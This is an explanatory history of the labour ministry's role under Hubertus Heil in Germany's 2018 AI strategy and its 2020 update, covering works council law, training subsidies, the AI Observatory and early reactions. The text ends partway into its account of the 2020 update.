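# Hubertus Heil and the labour side of Germany's AI strategy, 2018 and 2020

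## How the labour ministry came to co-write the strategy in 2018

Germany's federal government adopted an Artificial Intelligence Strategy on 15 November 2018 (the 2018 strategy) and revised it in December 2020 (the 2020 update). The ministries for economic affairs and research, both obvious authors for such a plan, wrote it with the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs (BMAS), whose minister was Hubertus Heil of the Social Democratic Party (SPD). The labour side of the strategy promises workers training, a say when their employer brings AI into the workplace, and an observatory to track what AI does to jobs.

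Heil was labour minister from March 2018 to May 2025, under Chancellors Angela Merkel and Olaf Scholz. He came to the job as a party manager with an interest in economic policy. He had sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since 1998, had twice been the SPD's general secretary, and had for a time been his parliamentary group's spokesman on telecommunications and post. In the mid-1990s he ran the office of a caucus for the party's workers' wing, and he belongs to the metalworkers' union IG Metall. In November 2026 he announced that he would stand for the party's co-leadership.

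BMAS is responsible for pensions, unemployment insurance, basic income support and labour law. Heil (2018) reminded parliament in *Rede des Bundesministers für Arbeit und Soziales, Hubertus Heil, zum Haushaltsgesetz 2019* that the ministry's budget is the largest in the federal government. Two of its tasks bear directly on AI. It drafts the law on what employers may do without their staff's agreement, and it oversees the Federal Employment Agency, which subsidises retraining.

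### Works councils, co-determination and the social partners

Employees of a German company can elect a works council, whose rights are set out in the Works Constitution Act. On some matters the employer need only inform or consult the council before deciding. On others the council has co-determination, so the employer cannot act alone and a conciliation board settles any deadlock. Co-determination already covered technical systems for monitoring staff before the government wrote its AI strategy. In the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), the ministries acknowledged that this gave works councils a say over AI that tracks employees' performance.

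Works councils are legally separate from trade unions. Unions bargain over pay and conditions with employers' associations, often for a whole industry at once. Germans call the two sides the social partners. Governments usually consult them before changing labour law, and BMAS is the ministry that deals with them.

Both channels are weaker than this description might suggest. Job Market Monitor's *Digital technologies could have a disruptive effect on future jobs* (2018) noted that collective bargaining and representation inside firms were both in decline. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that advises on economic policy, has since said that Germany's unions and employers' associations often know too little about AI to negotiate over it. Heil wanted AI introduced by agreement between employers and staff, but the institutions he was relying on covered fewer workers than they once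 had.

### From Work 4.0 to the July key points

BMAS had been studying how digital technology would change employment for three years before Heil arrived. In 2015 his predecessor, Andrea Nahles, opened a public debate called Work 4.0 (*Arbeiten 4.0*) with a conference and a green paper, and invited academics, unions, companies and charities to comment. Nahles (2016), *Rede von Andrea Nahles, Bundesministerin für Arbeit und Soziales*, her speech at the halfway conference, begins with a line from one of the submissions, that people will remain central to the firm whatever technology brings. Heil inherited that idea, which was also current in his party, the SPD. Nahles was the party's leader by June 2018, and Nahles (2018), *Solidarität im digitalen Kapitalismus*, discusses solidarity in the digital economy and refers to Karl Marx's 200th birthday.

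The plan for an AI strategy came from outside the labour ministry. The coalition agreement between the SPD and Merkel's Christian Democrats had already announced a national master plan for AI, according to the law firm Noerr's *German federal government* (2018). When Green members of parliament asked about the government's AI plans in spring 2018, the research ministry replied, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Konkrete Ziele und Vorhaben der Bundesregierung im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018). This is weak evidence that the research ministry was in charge, since it also sent the government's reply in November, when three ministries shared the lead.

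On 29 May 2018 the Chancellor held a hearing with AI experts. The government later listed the hearing among the foundations of the strategy but did not name the participants, so it is unclear whether Heil attended. A new cabinet committee on digitalisation was needed, according to an interview the government published in June, because nearly every ministry was by then handling the subject in its own field and someone had to bring the work together. The committee first met on 27 June, with the AI strategy on its agenda.

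Three weeks later, on 18 July, the cabinet adopted the German Federal Government's *Key points for a Federal Government Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a nine-page outline by the three ministries. One of its twelve fields of action was devoted to labour, as was one of its goals, that AI at work should develop people's skills, leave them self-determination and protect their health. There was no new money, and each ministry was to pay for its measures from its own budget. FIfF (2018), an association of computer professionals concerned with the social effects of their field, complained that the outline did not make clear how much the government would spend or define artificial intelligence. The November text dealt with both complaints.

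The three ministers' statements that day, published side by side on the government website de.digital, show how they had divided the subject. Peter Altmaier, the Christian Democratic economy minister, wanted to turn German research into products and make Germany a leading base for AI. Anja Karliczek, the research minister and also a Christian Democrat, spoke of AI that helps people and of growth and prosperity; her field was centres of excellence and new professorships. Heil agreed about global leadership but said Germany would have to invest just as much in the skills of its workforce as in technology, and that people and machines should cooperate, not compete. He presented this as a way to raise productivity, so he was not arguing for slowing the technology down.

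He also asked a new unit in his ministry, the Digital Labour Society Think Tank (*Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft*), to look around the world for good examples of AI designed for the people who work with it. Replying to questions from the Left party in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erarbeitung einer KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2018), the government said the think tank also organised BMAS's share of the drafting. It added that the three ministries were jointly responsible for the content and for bringing in the rest of the government, and that the consultancy Roland Berger was the only private contractor. The government did not explain in its reply why labour was one of the three. The most likely reasons, though this is inference, are that the ministry was responsible for works council law and training money and that the SPD did not want to leave the subject to two Christian Democrats.

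### What changed between July and November

In late summer and autumn, the ministries held six specialist forums and ran an online consultation, which drew 109 comments from associations, institutions and companies. On the labour chapter, participants pressed above all for a national training strategy to be adopted soon. They also said that many small firms could not release staff for courses because their order books were full.

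The labour passages came out of this longer and mostly firmer.

| Subject | Key points, July 2018 | 2018 strategy, November |
|---|---|---|
| Observatory | AI observatories at EU and international level, and unspecified "European and national institutions" to monitor effects at work | A German AI observatory, plus support for European and international ones |
| Works councils | Assess co-determination over AI and develop it "where necessary" | Amend two sections of the Works Constitution Act to mention AI; make it easier to call in an outside IT expert |
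| Employees' data | Monitor the effects of new applications | Examine a separate law on employee data protection |
| Auditing | No measure | Examine how to audit AI for use in companies |
| National Skills Strategy (joint plan for adult training) | Develop it with the social partners | Present it in summer 2019; give works councils a stronger right to initiate training |
| Experimentation spaces (publicly funded trials of AI in firms) | Set up a funding programme | Provide funding, with the social partners overseeing the trials; examine whether to issue funding guidelines |
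| Hubs for the Future (regional advice and training centres) | Set them up, mainly for staff and works councils | Start with one in each eastern state, then go nationwide |

The most important row in the table is the one on works councils. In July the government had promised only to look at the question, but in November it named the sections of the Act it would amend, which gave unions and opposition parties a specific commitment to hold it to. The two amendments were meant to clarify that existing rights applied to AI rather than create new ones. The strategy also promised funding for experimentation spaces, but the government was still examining whether to issue the funding guidelines.

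Outsiders cannot tell who pushed for which change. The whole chapter is written in the name of the federal government and links no measure to a particular ministry. It can still be credited to BMAS fairly safely, given its subject matter and the think tank's role in the drafting. There is less evidence of what Heil himself contributed. He was one of the three ministers who put the proposal to the cabinet, and he argued for it publicly under his own name, but neither the July nor the November text ties a particular passage to him. The case he chose to make in public can be attributed to him personally, although his speeches, like ministers' speeches generally, were partly office work. The cover of the manuscript of *Gute Arbeit in Europa* (2018), a talk on Europe he gave that August, names the ministry unit and the official who handled it.

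### Heil's case, and the forecasts behind it

When the cabinet adopted the strategy, the three ministers again issued statements together, which de.digital also published. Altmaier announced €3 billion, AI trainers for small and medium-sized firms, and a data infrastructure that could keep pace with the large platforms. Karliczek said that AI was made by people for people, and invited everyone to help shape its use. In Potsdam, according to the German Federal Government's *AI*, Altmaier spoke of about 1.3 per cent of additional economic growth, more than any fundamental innovation had brought since the steam engine. In an interview two days before the adoption, Merkel tied both Germany's prosperity and its ability to defend European values to leadership in AI.

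Heil was not alone in talking about people, but he focused on them as employees, who could lose their jobs and had to deal with an employer. He now demanded that Germany invest *at least* as much in people as in technologies. In July he had asked for *just* as much, though the difference may be partly due to the translation. He said that, as far as anyone knew, there would still be enough work, but it would be different work, so further training was central. He also made a point missing from his July statement, that employees must take an active part when their company introduces AI, because without involvement they would not accept it, and without acceptance the productivity gains would not come. He presumably chose this argument because employers could agree with it. On the same day, his party colleagues in parliament Schüle, Westphal and Tack (2018) wrote more bluntly in *Künstliche Intelligenz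 weitergedacht* that raising productivity could not be the only aim and that the well-being of workers had to count as well.

The budget did not obviously follow Heil's principle. The government said the €3 billion would go mainly to research, and neither announcement gave a figure for training. Retraining subsidies run through the Federal Employment Agency, so they would not have appeared in an AI budget anyway, but this also meant that nobody could check whether as much was being spent on people as on technology.

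Heil made the case at greater length in the Bundestag's budget debate of 23 November, where he described a visit to a Bosch plant in Stuttgart. Employees there were worried about the decline of diesel and about digitalisation. He said they had not asked him for an unconditional basic income but wanted protection from unemployment before it happened. People who favour a basic income often believe that society is running out of work. Heil thought they were wrong about that and also underrated what a proper job means to most people beyond the wage. A few conversations in Stuttgart are weak evidence for a claim about the future of work, but the numbers came a week later.

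In *Rede des Bundesministers für Arbeit und Soziales, Hubertus Heil, zum Qualifizierungschancengesetz*, Heil (2018) told the Bundestag on 30 November that automation and technical progress would eliminate about 1.3 million jobs in Germany by 2025, while about 2.1 million new ones would appear. He was speaking about a bill to subsidise training for people already in work, and gave the examples of roofers who learn to find a leak with a drone and car engineers who move from combustion engines to new drive systems and learn to work with AI. He wanted unemployment insurance to become an insurance for staying in work.

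He took the figures from his ministry's skilled-labour monitoring, which independent researchers carry out. Zika, Schneemann and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *BMAS-Prognose "Digitalisierte Arbeitswelt"*. It builds on occupational projections that the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the research arm of the Federal Employment Agency, and the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB) have run since 2007. They expected the working world of 2035 to differ from the present one by more than 7 million jobs. They saw no general shortage of labour, but too few people in medical and plumbing occupations and too many applicants for work in warehouses, cleaning and catering. These findings support Heil's position on training, but also show how hard it would be, since a warehouse worker would need more than a short course to become a nurse.

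His reassurance about the total is less well supported. Heil blamed technology for the 1.3 million losses but did not say what would create the 2.1 million jobs, and a growing economy adds jobs for many reasons. IAB and BIBB had also tried to isolate the effect of digitalisation by comparing scenarios with and without it. The press service idw's *Digitalisierung bringt große Umwälzungen am Arbeitsmarkt* reports that by 2035 digitalisation would remove about 1.5 million jobs and create nearly as many. The net effect would be close to zero, whereas Heil's figures appear to show a gain of 800,000 jobs.

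The ministry's forecasts then turned negative. In *Aktualisierte BMAS-Prognose "Digitalisierte Arbeitswelt"* (2020), Schneemann, Zika and colleagues expected 3.6 million jobs to be created and 5.3 million lost by 2040, though they were looking much further ahead, to years when the population would be shrinking, and had to account for the pandemic. None of these forecasts was specifically about AI. In 2025, the last year of Heil's forecast, the ifo Institute's *A Quarter of Companies in Germany Expect Job Cuts* found that most job losses from AI were still to come. Ifo researcher Klaus Wohlrabe called the effects on employment moderate so far, while more than a third of industrial firms expected AI to lead to job losses.

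## What the 2018 strategy promised workers

The world of work is one of twelve fields of action in the 2018 strategy. The German Federal Government also set three overarching goals of equal rank: to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI, to develop and use AI responsibly and for the common good, and to help integrate it into society through a broad public dialogue. The government planned to spend about €3 billion by 2025 and expected business, research institutions and the states to at least double that.

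The labour ministry (BMAS) had equal rank with the research and economy ministries but far less money for the strategy. In December 2018 the Greens asked which measures already had funding. The federal government's reply (Bundesregierung 2019) listed €61.5 million in the research ministry's budget for 2019, €29.9 million in the economy ministry's and €0.84 million in that of BMAS, which was less than one per cent of the total. The comparison is a little unfair to BMAS because it leaves out retraining subsidies and another €50 million in a central fund that the ministries had yet to divide up.

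The labour chapter, field 3.5, opens with an argument close to the one Heil was making in public. Machines should take over monotonous or dangerous tasks and leave people free to solve problems creatively, and companies will get the full productivity gains only if they design AI around the people who use it. The ministries promised to weigh employees' and companies' interests equally.

### How firm the promises were

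The government committed to some of the measures and promised only to consider others. The table keeps the verbs from the government's English version of the strategy and includes labour measures from outside field 3.5.

| Measure | Commitment | Date or condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Observatory | Will establish | None |
| International panel on AI | Supports a French proposal | Needs other governments |
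| Auditing of AI used in companies | Will examine | Depends on the observatories' findings |
| European and transatlantic dialogue on AI at work | Is initiating | None |
| Subsidised training for people in work | Bill already approved by cabinet | From 2019 |
| National Skills Strategy | Is developing, with the social partners | Summer 2019 |
| Works councils' right to initiate training | Will strengthen | No detail on how |
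| Skills monitoring | Will use the results | System already developed |
| Experimentation spaces | Will fund, but is only examining funding guidelines | None |
| Hubs for the Future | Will establish | Eastern states first |
| Regional centres for research on work | Will establish | None |
| Digital Work and Society Future Fund | Will establish | None |
| Talks between the social partners on AI | Will support | None |
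| Sections 90 and 95 of the Works Constitution Act | Will amend | None |
| Outside IT experts for works councils | Will make possible | Employer and council must agree |
| Separate law on employee data | Is exploring | Must comply with EU law |

The government gave dates only for training. That November, Heil defended the bill for the Opportunities for Qualifications Act in the Bundestag. It would open subsidies to employees whose jobs technology might replace, regardless of their age, previous education or company size. The state would pay part of the course fees and part of the employee's wages during the course, with higher rates for smaller firms. The National Skills Strategy was to pool federal and state programmes and make them easier to understand. In the consultation, small firms had raised the problem of who would pay for training and find the time for it, and the ministries left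 that to the skills strategy too.

The skills monitoring was meant to show where to direct these measures. It would produce projections for individual sectors, with several employment scenarios, and inform a wider plan for skilled labour that also covered recruitment from abroad.

The AI Observatory would track the spread of AI and its effects on work and society. It would also help shape studies and projects on designing socially acceptable technology. The government wanted to work with the European Commission, the OECD and the International Labour Organization to turn the findings into guidelines for AI at work, and to keep revising those guidelines.

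It also backed France's idea of an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The panel would also look at harm abroad, such as job losses in developing countries. Germany could only offer support, since no country can set up an international panel alone.

The promise on auditing was much weaker. The government would use the observatories' research to examine how to audit AI for use in companies, with benchmarks for employment, technical design, health and safety, data protection and the way people and machines interact. It did not say who would audit the systems or whether companies could still use one that failed. It was separately considering, in field 3.9 on regulation, public or private bodies to check algorithmic decisions. Companies might have to open their systems to these bodies, but without giving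 up trade secrets.

Researchers and practitioners were to use the European and transatlantic dialogue to identify conflicts of interest over AI at work early and to update the international standards on health and safety. The experimentation spaces had a similar purpose inside individual firms. The ministries admitted that it is often impossible to predict how machine learning will affect a workplace, so they wanted companies to try the technology, have researchers evaluate the results, and adjust. This is sensible given that uncertainty, but firms that volunteer for a trial overseen by the social partners probably treat their staff better than most.

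The Hubs for the Future were aimed above all at rural regions with ageing populations, and would teach employees, works councils, managers and the self-employed how to keep learning independently. A Centre for Digital Work would keep them informed about new research. A House of the Self-employed would advise freelancers and people working through online platforms on their right to form unions and ways to raise their pay. These people would gain little from the legal changes, because works councils represent employees.

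Field 3.12, on public dialogue, adds the Digital Work and Society Future Fund, which was to pay for competitions, education projects, citizens' labs in municipalities and talks between the social partners in particular industries. The fund had no stated budget. The government was more cautious in Field 3.6, on vocational training. It wanted basic knowledge of AI in curricula well beyond computer science, "where appropriate", and wrote that action on education had to come primarily from the states and the social partners.

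### The Works Constitution Act in 2018

The legal promises concern three provisions of very different strength, none of which mentioned AI in 2018.

Section 87(1) no. 6, the strongest of these provisions, gave works councils co-determination over the introduction and use of technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The labour courts had long applied it to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intended, so it covered much ordinary office software. An employer who wanted an AI system that recorded how fast people worked needed the council's agreement or a ruling from the conciliation board.

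The government promised that employers and works councils would be able to agree to call in an outside IT expert when they had to decide under this provision, because such decisions are complex and often urgent. It announced no change to the provision's wording. It is unclear how much the promise would have added, since works councils could already consult experts where their work required it, and both options needed the employer's agreement. The government also promised training and advice for works councils, to be worked out with the social partners.

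Section 90 applied earlier, at the planning stage. The employer had to inform the council in good time about planned buildings, technical installations, working methods and workplaces, and discuss with it how they would affect employees. The government would amend the section to make clear that these plans included the use of AI. This would have ended arguments about whether an employer had to mention a piece of software, but the employer could still generally have gone ahead without the council's agreement.

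Under section 95, an employer needed the council's consent to any guidelines for selecting people for recruitment, transfer, regrading or dismissal. In establishments with more than 500 employees, the council could also demand that the employer draw up such guidelines. The government wanted to clarify that the right applied when AI was involved in the selection. Recruitment software can rank applicants by many criteria, and an employer using it might otherwise claim that there were no guidelines to approve. The section covered only the general criteria, not the decision about a particular applicant.

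The amendments would have secured the works councils' rights over monitoring and selection but left them little power over other uses of AI. None of the three provisions let a council stop an employer from replacing jobs with software.

The separate law on employee data was the least definite of the legal plans. The government was looking into whether such a law could give companies more legal certainty and protect employees' control over their own data. It was similarly vague about "decent work by design", an idea it wanted to discuss publicly and eventually write into a digital bill of rights.

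### What the ministries thought could go wrong

The strategy covers only what the government called "weak" AI, which solves specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science and can optimise itself. It excludes "strong" AI, which matches or exceeds human intellectual capabilities. The ministries divided weak AI into five areas: automated proofs and logical deduction, expert systems, pattern recognition including machine learning, robotics, and interaction with people through language, images and gestures.

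The government's focus on weak AI shaped its concerns. The labour chapter treats AI as a tool that employers may use to cut jobs, watch staff or select them unfairly, and the remedies it offers are retraining, co-determination and data protection. Elsewhere in the strategy, the government discussed cyberattacks, manipulation and discrimination, but it did not consider what would happen if AI systems became as capable as people in all areas. This was a defensible approach to labour policy in 2018, since employers could only buy weak AI, but it meant that nobody asked what workers should retrain for if the technology kept improving.

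In field 3.6, the ministries wrote that "humans will always be superior to technical systems" at critical thinking, creativity, emotional intelligence, communication and cooperation, and concluded that AI would make room in education for more teaching of social and creative skills. They gave no evidence that humans would always be superior. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The same month METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The ministries' claim has failed for at least some kinds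 of critical and creative thinking, though neither result is much evidence about emotional intelligence or cooperation.

The strategy also warns, based on recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission, the government's advisory body on data and algorithms, that people will lose skills they now have as machines take over tasks. It says society needs to discuss which of these skills to preserve for future generations, but the labour chapter contains no measure for this.

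### First reactions

The day before the cabinet met, Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, responded by comparing AI to the wheel and the steam engine and calling €500 million a year far too little for something so important (Bitkom, 2018). Joana Cotar of the far-right AfD made the same complaint in the Bundestag on 15 February 2019. She compared the figure with the equivalent of $150 billion that China was to invest by 2030 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Plenarprotokoll 19/81*, 2019). She also claimed that the ministries' contractor, Roland Berger, had produced the strategy rather than the government.

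The German government replied that the €3 billion covered only federal spending, that a fair comparison had to include the states, and that the figure also left out industry's own considerable spending. It added that most American federal spending on AI was in the defence budget. These accounting points are reasonable, but even €6 billion would have been small compared with Cotar's figure for China.

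The 2019 budget contained €50 million in new central funding and permission to commit another €450 million, but the ministries could use neither until they had agreed on a joint plan. On the day of the debate, however, Bitkom described the full €500 million as planned "for this year" and urged the government to put it into flagship projects. Berg thought companies had even more to do than politicians. Half of them expected AI to matter greatly for German competitiveness, but only one in nine was using or discussing it, so most works councils had probably not yet encountered the technology that the labour chapter covered.

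Berg also objected that nobody would benefit if the state put billions into basic research and then banned companies from using the results. He did not mention works councils. In the ministries' consultation, some participants had feared that stricter regulation would deter investment, while others had wanted it to deal with opaque decisions. For the workplace, the ministries relied on the same argument as Heil, that employees accept AI when they have a say in it. This is plausible, but the ministries cited no studies to support it.

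The opposition mainly criticised the strategy as vague. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019), the liberal FDP told the research committee in December 2018 that the strategy was a jumble of different ministries' ideas and lacked any way to measure success. Two days later, the Green members Janecek, Christmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Schwerpunkte und stringente Umsetzung der Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung* that the government had set no clear priorities, deadlines or indicators, and had often expressed hopes where it should have announced measures.

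The government replied that AI was developing too quickly for anyone to predict its effects on particular applications, and that priorities would only narrow the options. That may be a good reason not to bet on one branch of robotics, but it did not stop the government from giving dates for some measures in the same reply. The AI Observatory would start in 2019 as part of the ministry's Digital Labour Society Think Tank, and the funding rules for the eastern hubs would probably appear in the first quarter. For the experimentation spaces and the Future Fund, the government promised only to finish the plans by the end of the year. The SPD members Schüle and Mohrs (2019), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, nevertheless defended the strategy as a clear plan for implementation, although it did not provide one for most of the labour measures.

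Few critics objected to the labour chapter. None of the FDP's thirteen demands or the sixteen listed from the AfD's motion concerned works councils or training for employees. The FDP wanted small firms to have cheap experimentation spaces with few rules, whereas the government wanted the social partners to oversee such spaces. The Greens asked whether AI in recruitment needed regulation beyond section 95. The government said it would also examine the rules on employee data and would leave it to the observatory to identify any other gaps.

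The government had set up a focus group on AI and work that included unions, employers' associations and researchers, which gave unions a formal way to influence what came next. Some on the union side wanted firmer law. Böckler Impuls (2019), the newsletter of the unions' research foundation, later reported that the labour lawyer Thomas Klebe had called for a ban on complete personality profiles and on the use of employees' health data, and wanted a human to make the final decision on hiring. He was criticising draft ethics guidelines by a group of EU experts, but the German strategy contained no such bans either. The union federation DGB gave the EU experts some credit for recognising that employers and employees have unequal power and information.

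The government's existing answer to Klebe's last point was the EU's data protection regulation, which in principle gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. An employer can get around that right fairly easily by having a manager approve the software's ranking.

In the February Bundestag debate, research minister Anja Karliczek presented the strategy for the government. She described four pillars: help for business, the competition for talent, research networks, and values based on the Christian view of humanity. She did not mention co-determination or retraining, and Heil did not speak.

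## The observatory, the training measures and the December 2020 update

In February 2019 the federal government expected the AI Observatory to start that year. By November it had postponed the opening to March 2020, as it announced in *Zwischenbericht ein Jahr KI-Strategie* (2019), its report on the strategy's first twelve months. BMAS opened the observatory on 3 March 2020 as a project of its think tank, the Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft, known in English as the Policy Lab Digital, Work & Society. About 300 people from politics, research and civil society attended the opening at Café Moskau in Berlin. In *A look back at 2020 for the Policy Lab* (2020), the think tank's staff wrote that the event already seemed to belong to a different time, because the pandemic had sent millions of people home to work.

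### The observatory's first months

The observatory had five areas of work: forecasting technology and assessing its consequences, AI in employment and welfare offices, rules for AI, international cooperation, and public dialogue. The federal government listed them in November 2020 in reply to the FDP, which had asked what the observatory had observed and what followed from those observations. The government described projects but reported no observations. The observatory had been running for only eight months, during a pandemic. The cabinet adopted the 2020 update three weeks after this reply, so the ministries probably had few findings to draw on.

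The German Informatics Society led one of the projects, a study of how to certify AI applications. It was relevant to the 2018 promise to examine how to audit AI in companies, though it was still only research. The government had also announced that one of the observatory's first measures would be a study on explaining the decisions of AI systems in factories and human resources departments, but it did not mention this study in the reply.

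The observatory also needed indicators of how AI affects work. A government study published in spring 2020 had found that only about 6 per cent of German companies used AI, but this figure does not measure the effects on their workers. In May the observatory held a workshop with researchers, companies, social partners and civil society groups to discuss possible indicators. It planned to publish the first ones in 2021, according to the 2020 update (German Federal Government, 2020).

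Germany was also a major supporter of an OECD programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills (AI-WIPS), which dealt with similar questions. The OECD published a paper on identifying and measuring developments in AI science, algorithms and technologies in the month of the workshop. Its review of research on AI's effects on jobs and wages came out in January 2021, too late for the update.

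The observatory's clearest early result was helping to set up the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France launched in June 2020 with Germany as a founding member. The German government had promised in 2018 to support France's idea of a global panel on AI.

In a statement on the *Policy Lab Digital, Work & Society* page of re:publica 2019, a digital conference in Berlin, Heil said he wanted the government to keep investing heavily in research and technology transfer, but also to give the process a direction, with people and the benefits to society at the centre. This was much the same as his position in 2018.

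The digital industry association welcomed the observatory but was wary of its tone. Its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, said on the opening day that AI aroused irrational fears and that Germany needed more people who got things done, not more who issued warnings (Bitkom (2020)). He wanted companies to try out AI and observe the results before anyone wrote rules for it. BMAS was planning much the same with its experimentation spaces, so they disagreed mainly about whether workers' fears were reasonable.

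### How the training subsidies worked

The Opportunities for Qualifications Act took effect on 1 January 2019. It rewrote section 82 of the third book of Germany's Social Code, under which the Federal Employment Agency pays training subsidies. The subsidies were meant for employees whose work could be replaced by technology, those otherwise affected by structural change, and those who wanted to train for an occupation with a shortage of workers.

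Employees also normally had to have finished their vocational training at least four years earlier, and could not have taken another course under the same provision in the previous four years. The course had to last more than 160 hours and teach skills beyond those needed for a short-term adjustment to the current job. Even when these conditions were met, the agency had discretion over funding, and the amount depended on the size of the establishment.

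| Employees | Maximum share of course fees | Maximum share of wages during the course |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 100 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 10 to 249 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 250 to 2,499 | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 2,500 or more | 15 per cent (20 with a company or collective agreement on training) | 25 per cent |

Suppose a course costs €4,000 and keeps an employee away from work for two months, during which she earns €6,000. If she works for a joinery with eight employees, the agency can pay all the fees and €4,500 of her wages, and the owner pays the remaining €1,500. If she works in a car plant with 5,000 employees and no agreement on training, the agency can pay €600 of the fees and €1,500 of the wages, and the company pays the remaining €7,900. The rules were more generous for some groups, such as people without a vocational qualification.

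The sliding scale makes sense because large companies can more easily pay for training themselves. But it only partly solved the problem that small firms had raised in the 2018 consultation, since the joinery would still lose an eighth of its workforce for two months. The minimum course length was another obstacle. If the drone course for roofers that Heil had used to promote the bill lasted only a few days, it would have been far too short to qualify. The Act suited his other example, the car engineers, better.

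Heil and research minister Karliczek presented the National Skills Strategy on 12 June 2019, together with the social partners, the states and the Federal Employment Agency, which met the government's deadline of summer 2019. The strategy was an agreement by each partner to take measures in its own field, so it gave employees no new rights by itself. In the interim report that November, the government still described most of its contribution in the future tense.

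Parliament extended the subsidies in spring 2020 with the Work of Tomorrow Act (*Arbeit-von-morgen-Gesetz*). It reduced the minimum length of a course to just over 120 hours and gave people without a vocational qualification a right to support if they trained for one. Employers of any size could get an extra five percentage points towards both fees and wages if they had a company or collective agreement on training. They could get another ten points if at least a fifth of their staff needed new skills, or at least a tenth of staff in firms with 10 to 249 employees.

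A car plant that met both conditions could now receive €3,600 towards the €10,000 in the example above, up from €2,100. The bonus for agreements gave companies a financial reason to negotiate, which fitted Heil's view that employers and staff should manage technological change together. Neither law was specifically about AI, and the subsidies were equally available to workers whose jobs were threatened by the decline of diesel.

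### Experimentation spaces, hubs and the ministry's contacts

In October 2019 BMAS added AI to an existing programme for companies and public authorities, with a term of three years, rather than write separate funding rules for the AI experimentation spaces. It had discussed the plan with the steering group of its New Quality of Work initiative, whose members included the main employers' associations, the DGB and several large unions. The social partners therefore had some influence over the programme as a whole, as the government had promised, though we cannot infer from this how much say employees had in individual trials.

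BMAS planned to present the first five hubs, all in eastern Germany, together with the Centre for Digital Work at an event in Leipzig on 25 November 2019. The government gave no funding figures for the hubs or the experimentation spaces in the interim report.

The Left party, which suspected that lobbyists were influencing how BMAS carried out the strategy, obtained more detail on spending. The Bundesregierung's *Einflussnahme von Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertretern auf die Umsetzung der KI-Strategie* (2019), its reply of October 2019, names two contractors. BMAS had commissioned €34,678.98 of work from the consultancy gsub to administer the experimentation spaces, and €28,512.40 from the agency Pixelpark to support two workshops on a platform for public-interest technology. These small sums were for preparatory work and do not indicate what the trials would cost. The ministry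 declined to list the position papers it had received, saying it had no duty to record them, so the Left could not check whose proposals the ministry had adopted.

The same reply lists six outside events on AI that Heil had attended since taking office:

- a conference of the newspaper *Die Zeit* on AI, in August 2018
- a discussion on the future of work in Germany and Europe, in October 2018
- a conference of the services union ver.di on who controls whom when people work with AI, in May 2019
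- a workshop of the chemical industry's employers and union, also in May 2019
- a visit to the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Kaiserslautern, in August 2019
- a panel at a human resources trade fair in Cologne, in September 2019

Björn Böhning, a state secretary in Heil's ministry, had attended 18 events on the list. The government warned that the list might be incomplete, and some of the events were about digitalisation in general. Böhning also chaired the meetings on the experimentation spaces. It seems that he did much of the ministry's regular work with outside groups on AI, while Heil appeared on selected occasions, often with unions or employers.

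The platform for public-interest technology started in September 2020 as the Civic Innovation Platform, with a competition for ideas. BMAS seems to have developed it from the Digital Work and Society Future Fund promised in 2018. If so, its scope had narrowed, because the fund was also supposed to pay for talks between the social partners.

### The IBM and ver.di study

BMAS also cooperated on a study that IBM Germany and ver.di had commissioned together. The two sides normally met to negotiate pay and conditions, but had agreed to look at AI outside those talks. Fregin, Levels and colleagues (2020) published the results on 9 December 2020 as *Künstliche Intelligenz*. Researchers from Maastricht University and the consultancy INPUT Consulting did the fieldwork at two large companies that were already using AI.

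IBM and ver.di studied CARL, a human resources chatbot at Siemens. At Telekom's customer service company, they studied PIA, which automates steps on a service agent's computer, and a digital assistant called Frag Magenta. They wanted to know what such systems could do, how the systems changed the roles of specialists and managers, which skills people would need and how companies could support the change. They deliberately did not examine how many jobs AI would replace across the labour market.

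The case studies could therefore help a works council decide what to ask about a chatbot, but they could not show whether fears of job losses were justified. In the introduction, the researchers and their co-authors from industry wrote that reliable long-term forecasts were hardly possible, but that fear of mass unemployment in Germany was probably unfounded for at least the next decade. They also expected human labour to create a smaller share of value. Companies like Siemens and Telekom are not typical employers, since they have far more resources for introducing AI than a small firm. IBM sells AI systems, and the publication includes a chapter on IBM's Watson tools.

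The two sponsors had different expectations of AI. Norbert Janzen, IBM's labour director, associated it above all with freedom, because it could take over time-consuming routine work. Christoph Schmitz of ver.di's national executive asked who would be in control, whether work pressure would rise and what people's professional experience would still be worth.

Heil's foreword was closer to Schmitz. He began with the pandemic, when people longed for scientific progress in the form of a vaccine, and then turned to the unease that progress also causes. He named three fears about AI: losing one's job, losing control over one's work, and discrimination. He wrote that his ministry first had to understand how companies were using the technology and then shape its use, and that it needed outside expertise and partners to do this. The aim was to turn technological change into social progress.

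Heil gave employees' fears more weight here than in 2018, when he had stressed productivity, though this was to be expected in a study half commissioned by a union. He mentioned the observatory and the experimentation spaces but not co-determination or any change in the law. He also wrote that the study gave concrete answers about the effects of AI at work, whereas IBM and ver.di called it a pilot study for which they first had to work out many of the questions.

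### What changed in the 2020 update

The cabinet had adopted the update a week earlier, on 2 December. The three ministries had held seven expert forums to prepare it, one of them on rules for human-centric AI at work and in society. They replaced the twelve fields of action with five priorities: minds, research, transfer and application, the regulatory framework, and society. The new initiatives focused on the pandemic, the environment and international cooperation.

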